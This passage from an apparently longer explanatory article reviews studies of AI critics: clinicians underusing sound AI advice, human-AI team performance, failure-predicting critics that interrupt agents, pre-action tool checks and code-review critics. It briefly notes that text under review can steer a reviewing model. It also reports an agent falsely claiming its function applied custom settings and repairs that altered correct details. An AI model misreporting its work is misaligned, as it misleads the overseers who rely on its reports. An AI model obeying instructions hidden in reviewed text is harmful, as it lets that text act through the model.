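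People can also trust a critic too little. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had shown a red warning. They rated 91.8% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, followed part of it in 57.3% and ignored it in the rest. The experts judged the clinician's choice unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these involved advice they had rated safe and appropriate, so clinicians in this trial more often failed to make full use of good advice than followed bad advice.

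The trial does not establish why clinicians held back. False alarms may not be the reason, since the tool's red warnings were mostly sound. Clinicians had a median of 11 minutes per patient, and they may have known something that was not in the notes. Telling them to be more sceptical of the critic would not have helped, though it might have helped the radiologists.

### When does a team beat its better member?

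A team of a person and a model can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the model alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the teams scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

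The second comparison is demanding because an organisation often does not know in advance whether the person or the model will do better, and taking the higher of two measured scores slightly favours whichever was lucky. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, their 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older systems and almost entirely different studies, found a similar shortfall of 0.23.

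Teams did better when the person and the AI divided the work. This is only a correlation, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The video caption arrangement fits this pattern, since the model wrote the captions and the experts checked them. The DeepMind test also divided the work, by giving people the sentences on which they were more accurate.

Dividing the work is more likely to help if the person has information that the model lacks. A clerk can phone the customer and ask about the seat, while a model that has only the emails can at best report that they are inconclusive. If the clerk only rereads the emails after a strong critic has checked them, she may introduce mistakes without adding anything useful.

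Conversation with a model may help too. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama 3.1 8B alone 39%. After adjustment for question difficulty and people's ability, working with GPT-4o raised accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16. Teams with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, and people improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself.

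The same analysis gave a very different result for an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with an explanation and could not reply. On every question where the advice was wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. Being able to question a model may help people notice its mistakes, but the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems, which may explain part of the difference.

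Riedl and Weidmann also found that the people who were best at solving problems alone were not always the best at solving them with a model. People who were better at working out what the model knew gained more from working with it. An agency choosing a clerk to work with a critic could therefore test candidates with the critic, rather than rely only on their accuracy without it.

The best arrangement can change as people gain experience. In a later round of the DeepMind study, people without help checked facts with 82.7% accuracy across all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Sending them the doubtful cases was still more accurate than using the model alone. But the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with the model's verdicts and confidence now lowered their accuracy.

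## When should an agent be interrupted with a critique?

The booking agent makes a dozen or more decisions before it produces a finished record to check. It reads the emails, looks up the fair, searches for flights, picks a seat and pays. A critic can comment after every step, only before irreversible actions such as the payment, or only once the work is finished.

| Position | What the critic can see | What an unnecessary objection costs |
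|---|---|---|
| After every step | The request and the steps so far, but not where they lead | The agent may abandon a correct course |
| Before an irreversible action | The steps so far and the exact action about to happen | A delay, if the objection only holds the action |
| After the finished work | The whole result and, if the system keeps it, the history | A needless revision, though the original can be kept |

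A critic that steps in later can see more of the agent's work but has less chance to prevent errors. Checking early and often, however, lets false alarms add up over a long task. If a critic wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 15 correct steps is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. A critic with the same false alarm rate that reads only the finished record would wrongly object to 5% of correct records.

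Ordinary code can check every step with less compute. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system that writes data-processing programs and applies fixed rules to the output of each step. In one task, an agent merged three files that had no column names, and the program treated the first line of data as the names. The merge produced 260 times too many rows but no error message. A rule that warns when a table grows fivefold caught this, and the system redid the merge. The problem would have been hard to notice in the final answer, which was an average.

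### An accurate critic that made agents worse

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a model critic that could interrupt an agent at any step. The critic was a small language model trained on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled by whether the run eventually succeeded. It estimated the probability that a new attempt would fail.

On tasks it had not seen in training, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means it gave a random step from a failed run a higher failure estimate than a random step from a successful run about 94% of the time.

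When the estimate exceeded 60%, the system interrupted the agent. It either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning that it might lead to failure. The researchers tried both methods with the critic's raw estimates and with estimates corrected for overconfidence, giving four set-ups.

The tasks were 100 questions that require combining several facts (HotPotQA), 30 harder assistant tasks (GAIA) and 202 tasks in a simulated household (ALFWorld). The table gives average success rates in percent.

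| Tasks | Agent | Without critic | With critic, worst to best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7–54.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7–70.3 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7–38.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9–14.5 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3–31.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2–16.7 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9–8.6 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4–15.8 |
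| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3–16.6 |

No set-up helped any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. On HotPotQA, even the best set-up for MiniMax lowered its score by about 26 percentage points, while the best for GLM left its score unchanged. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on household tasks, which it nearly always failed. On its own, that gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for the four set-ups.

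Most of the harm from using a critic seems to come from the interruption itself. In a comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen answered 57% of the questions correctly without a critic and 51% with one. When the system interrupted just as often but at random steps, Qwen answered 49% correctly. Using the critic's predictions of failure to time the interruptions therefore raised accuracy by about two points over random timing.

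Qwen was asked which *Roseanne* star is in *Scream 2* and had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, immediately. The critic interrupted, and Qwen started a search. The critic interrupted the search too, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax left 3.3% of the HotPotQA questions unanswered without the critic and 46.1% with it.

In every attempt the critic spoiled, the agent alone would have succeeded within its first two steps. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend withholding critiques at the start, which recovered two to three points. This advice may not carry over to other tasks, since Qwen's gain on household tasks disappeared when the critic could interrupt only late.

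A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the small one. Longer feedback, written by the agent's own model, raised Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. A critic that correctly predicts failure may still not identify the cause, and without the cause the agent doesn't know what to fix.

### What a 50-task pilot can show

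Vasudev and colleagues propose testing a critic on a small set of tasks before using it. The agent does each task with and without the critic. The recovery rate *r* is the correction rate applied to whole attempts, and the disruption rate *d* is the corruption rate. In terms of the failure rate, the earlier break-even condition is

failure rate > *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*)

In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen alone failed on 42 and succeeded on 58. The critic rescued 7 of the failures (17%) and disrupted 11 of the successes (19%), a net loss of four correct answers. At these rates, the critic would help only if Qwen alone failed on more than 53% of questions.

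The pilot itself used 50 household tasks. Qwen failed on 89.3% of its attempts, with a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%:

threshold = 56 ÷ (12 + 56) = 82%

change in success = 0.893 × 12 − 0.107 × 56 = +4.7 points

Since the 89% failure rate is above the 82% threshold, the pilot predicted that interruption would help. Interruption did help in the full trial of 202 tasks, by 1.1 to 2.8 points depending on the set-up. But the pilot greatly overestimated the benefit. Qwen failed even more often in the full trial (94.2%), and at the pilot's rates it should have gained about 8 points.

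A likely reason is that the disruption rate is calculated from very few successes. The published percentages fit 50 tasks run three times and 16 successes without the critic, 9 of which became failures when it was added. The true disruption rate could therefore be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. That uncertainty alone means the threshold could be anywhere from 71% to 87%.

The travel agency would have the opposite problem, too few failures to estimate the recovery rate. But a small pilot could rule out a harmful critic. If 45 of 50 bookings succeeded without the critic, and the critic disrupted 5 of those 45, it would have to rescue all 5 failures to break even.

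A high failure rate does not by itself make interruption worthwhile either. Qwen failed 90% of the time when it had to write a software repair in a single attempt, and neither kind of interruption raised its success rate. When interruption recovers no failures, the threshold is 100%.

The evidence for the rule has gaps. The researchers checked a pilot's forecast only in the household setting, and some of their published counts do not fit their results. An appendix lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM across the two question sets, which would be a clear gain, but GLM's success rate never rose on either set.

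### Choosing among finished attempts

The same critic can also be used after the agent has finished two attempts, to pick the better one. Vasudev and colleagues calculated how much each approach could gain on HotPotQA if the critic were never wrong. Interrupting only the attempts that would otherwise fail would raise Qwen's success rate from 57.0% to 64.7%, while always picking the better of two finished attempts would raise it to 68.0%. MiniMax would rise from 64.0% to 68.0% with interruption and 75.0% with selection, and GLM from 70.3% to 75.0% and 77.0%.

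Using a critic to choose among finished attempts has an advantage over using it to interrupt an agent. The critic may still pick a wrong attempt, but it can't derail a correct one partway through. It also sees the outcome of each attempt before judging it.

Real critics are far from this ideal. In a small test on questions where one attempt was right and the other wrong, the critic picked the right one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. The samples are too small to show whether the critic chooses better than chance.

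A second attempt also roughly doubles the work, and it is only possible if the first has no lasting effects. The booking agent can draft two itineraries to compare, but both attempts would have to stop before paying for a flight.

### Before an action takes effect

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) placed critics directly before an agent's tool calls in 580 simulated tasks, including customer service, email and calendar tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether each call had valid details, whether the agent had skipped a necessary tool, and whether the call was needed. If a check failed, the agent received a message identifying the problem, such as a missing detail, and could retry up to twice before the system blocked the call and alerted a person.

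Without the checks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 429 of 580 tasks (74.0%). The checks turned 30 of the 151 failures (19.9%) into successes and 2 of the 429 successes (0.5%) into failures, which raised the success rate to 78.8%. At these rates, the checks improve overall success if the agent would otherwise fail more than about 2% of tasks. The threshold in the household pilot was 82%.

This is the strongest evidence here for interruption, but it comes from a favourable test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the tasks and judged the results, and each task had a single correct sequence of tool calls. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells a platform for agents.

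The specific messages may explain part of the contrast with the household pilot, though the critic was also much larger and the tasks were different. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares messages more directly, using a critic that checked tool calls for users who gave ambiguous instructions. Specific feedback cut wrongly blocked calls to 2.9%, less than a third of the rate with generic feedback, and raised the share of completed tasks to 22.1%. On unfamiliar kinds of task, completion stayed near 2% with every version of the critic.

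Text under review can also influence the model reviewing it, so a critic needs to treat any instructions in that text as material to check.

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on what the action puts at stake:

value of a check = *e* × recall × loss avoided − (1 − *e*) × false alarm rate × cost of a delay − cost of the check

Suppose 10% of bookings are wrong, and the critic has the 60% recall and 6.7% false alarm rate from the earlier example. A wrong flight loses €300, and holding a correct payment for a few minutes costs €2. On average, the check then avoids a loss of €18 per booking and causes 12 cents of needless delay. A check before a flight search would avoid a loss of only a fraction of a cent, because the agent can simply repeat the search. The calculation assumes that an objection only pauses the payment while somebody checks the facts. If the agent has to rework the booking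 instead, it may disrupt a correct one.

### Can agents repair a rejected action?

A model may fail to fix an error even when the critique is correct and detailed. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 tasks, each with an average of seven kinds of rule. The rules included limits on the number of tool calls, a required order of calls and a maximum length for the answer. A program checked every step and explained any violation. People had reviewed the program's code, so false alarms should have been rare, and the main difficulty left was fixing the violations.

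Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations. Every other model corrected less than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%. Some violations left little that the agent could correct, because the task ended when an agent used too many rounds.

An agent that repairs its mistakes well can make up for careless first attempts. With reasoning switched on, Claude solved 34.2% of the tasks but only 14.8% without breaking any rule, so more than half of its successes included a repaired violation. GPT-5.2 broke fewer rules and repaired fewer violations. It solved 24.5% of the tasks overall and 18.2% without a violation.

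Repairs could also introduce errors. When Claude and Kimi K2.5 reasoned at length, they sometimes changed correct details while fixing others. For example, if the payment service rejects the €395 total, the booking agent might fix the total but also change a correct date. A critic therefore needs to check the whole revised version, not only the field it flagged.

### After the work is finished

Khurana also tested a final plausibility check, in which a single model call examines the finished answer and can send the system back to plan again. On eight selected hard tasks, the system with this check corrected three of five wrong answers and kept all three right ones. Each check added 3.2 seconds, not counting any new attempt it caused.

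Eight tasks are far too few to rely on. Three corrections in five tasks are compatible with a true correction rate from about 15% to 95%, and no corruptions in three tasks are compatible with a corruption rate as high as 63%. The tasks were also selected, so the result may not hold for other tasks.

Criticising plans before any code ran did worse in the same system. DeepSeek answered 61% of 100 database questions correctly with critique of its plans and 68% without, and critique raised the average time from 133 to 357 seconds. A difference of seven questions could be chance, but critique also lowered accuracy from 64% to 59% when the system made no repairs to its code. According to Khurana, the critic raised unlikely cases, such as a search with no results, and the changes made to handle them introduced errors. Critique may help more with plans for harder tasks, since plans for simple questions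 have less to correct.

A critic of finished work may miss problems because it does not know how the work was produced. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this history helps by having GPT-5.6 Sol review 339 programs by coding agents and counting how many of 882 reference comments it recovered. The model recovered 23.0% when it saw only the changes and the surrounding code, and 25.9% when it also had the full record of the agent's work. An organised map of that record, linked to the evidence, raised the share to 30.4%. The agent's messages alone gave 29.0% and used fewer tokens than the map.

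In one case, an agent wrote that its new function would still apply developers' custom settings. The reviewer checked this claim and found that the function didn't apply them.

A model wrote the reference comments by checking each program against a known solution, so a reviewer could find a real fault that was not on the list. The low percentages therefore don't measure the share of all faults that reviewers found. But the comparison suggests an exception to the earlier advice to withhold the booking agent's reasoning from a fresh reviewer. The agent's notes could be useful as a list of claims to test, such as "fair opens on the 19th, so fly on the 18th".

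### Code review critics in use

Critics of this kind are most widely used in code review. Since August 2025, Google's coding agent Jules has had a critic that reviews each finished change before the user sees it. The critic flags problems and Jules revises the change, and they can repeat this until the critic flags nothing more (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025, *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*). Google gave no measured results at the launch.

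In April 2026, GitHub added a critic called Rubber Duck to its coding agent, Copilot. The critic runs on a model from a different developer than the agent's main model. Copilot consults it sparingly: after drafting a plan, after writing complex code, and after writing tests but before running them. GitHub reported that, with GPT-5.4 as the critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap to the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of difficult programming problems. On long problems involving at least three files, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher with the critic than without it.

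In one of these problems, the critic found that a loop overwrote the same entry each time, so every search silently omitted three of four categories. The announcement does not include the underlying success rates or a comparison with a critic consulted at other times, so it does not show that these are the best moments to interrupt, or how much of the gain came from using a second model. In May, GitHub (2026) added a Claude critic for sessions that run on GPT.

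GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes further precautions against needless disruption. The critic cannot change files, ignores style, and separates faults that must be fixed from suggestions. The main agent decides what to do with the feedback. Copilot usually skips the critic for small changes, because each consultation adds delay and the cost of another model.

For *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 comments by code review agents in 341 projects. Developers had marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of OpenAI Codex's.

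These are not accuracy rates. The researchers read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the advice without closing the thread. In 67, the developer rejected the comment as wrong, and in another 112, the developer had written the code that way on purpose, often because of a constraint the agent could not see. Most unresolved comments had no reply, so nobody knows how many were false alarms.

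A fault may remain after the comment about it is marked as resolved. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, built artificial histories of small programs in which the status of every fault was known. A rule that treated a fault as resolved once the commented line had changed was wrong for 73% of the versions that still had the fault. Because the histories were artificial, this figure does not estimate how often the rule would fail in real projects.

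Tests with known bugs give a better idea of what current critics catch. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 listed 71.9% of the bugs in proposed changes among its top five findings, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6. It did worse on large industrial projects. Agents did much worse in *PROBE* (2026), where they searched for bugs that a project's maintainers later fixed. The best run found under 21% of them, and no more than 8.1% of any agent's findings matched one of these bugs. Some of the other findings may be real bugs that nobody had fixed.

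More searching found more bugs but cost much more. In *PROBE*, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall rose from 11.4% to 20.8% as the cost rose from $276 to $1,185. A single review by Claude Opus 5 in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cost $2.97 and took 9.8 minutes. One such review is easy to justify before a change goes live. Equally thorough reviews after each of 15 steps would cost about $45 and add nearly two and a half hours.
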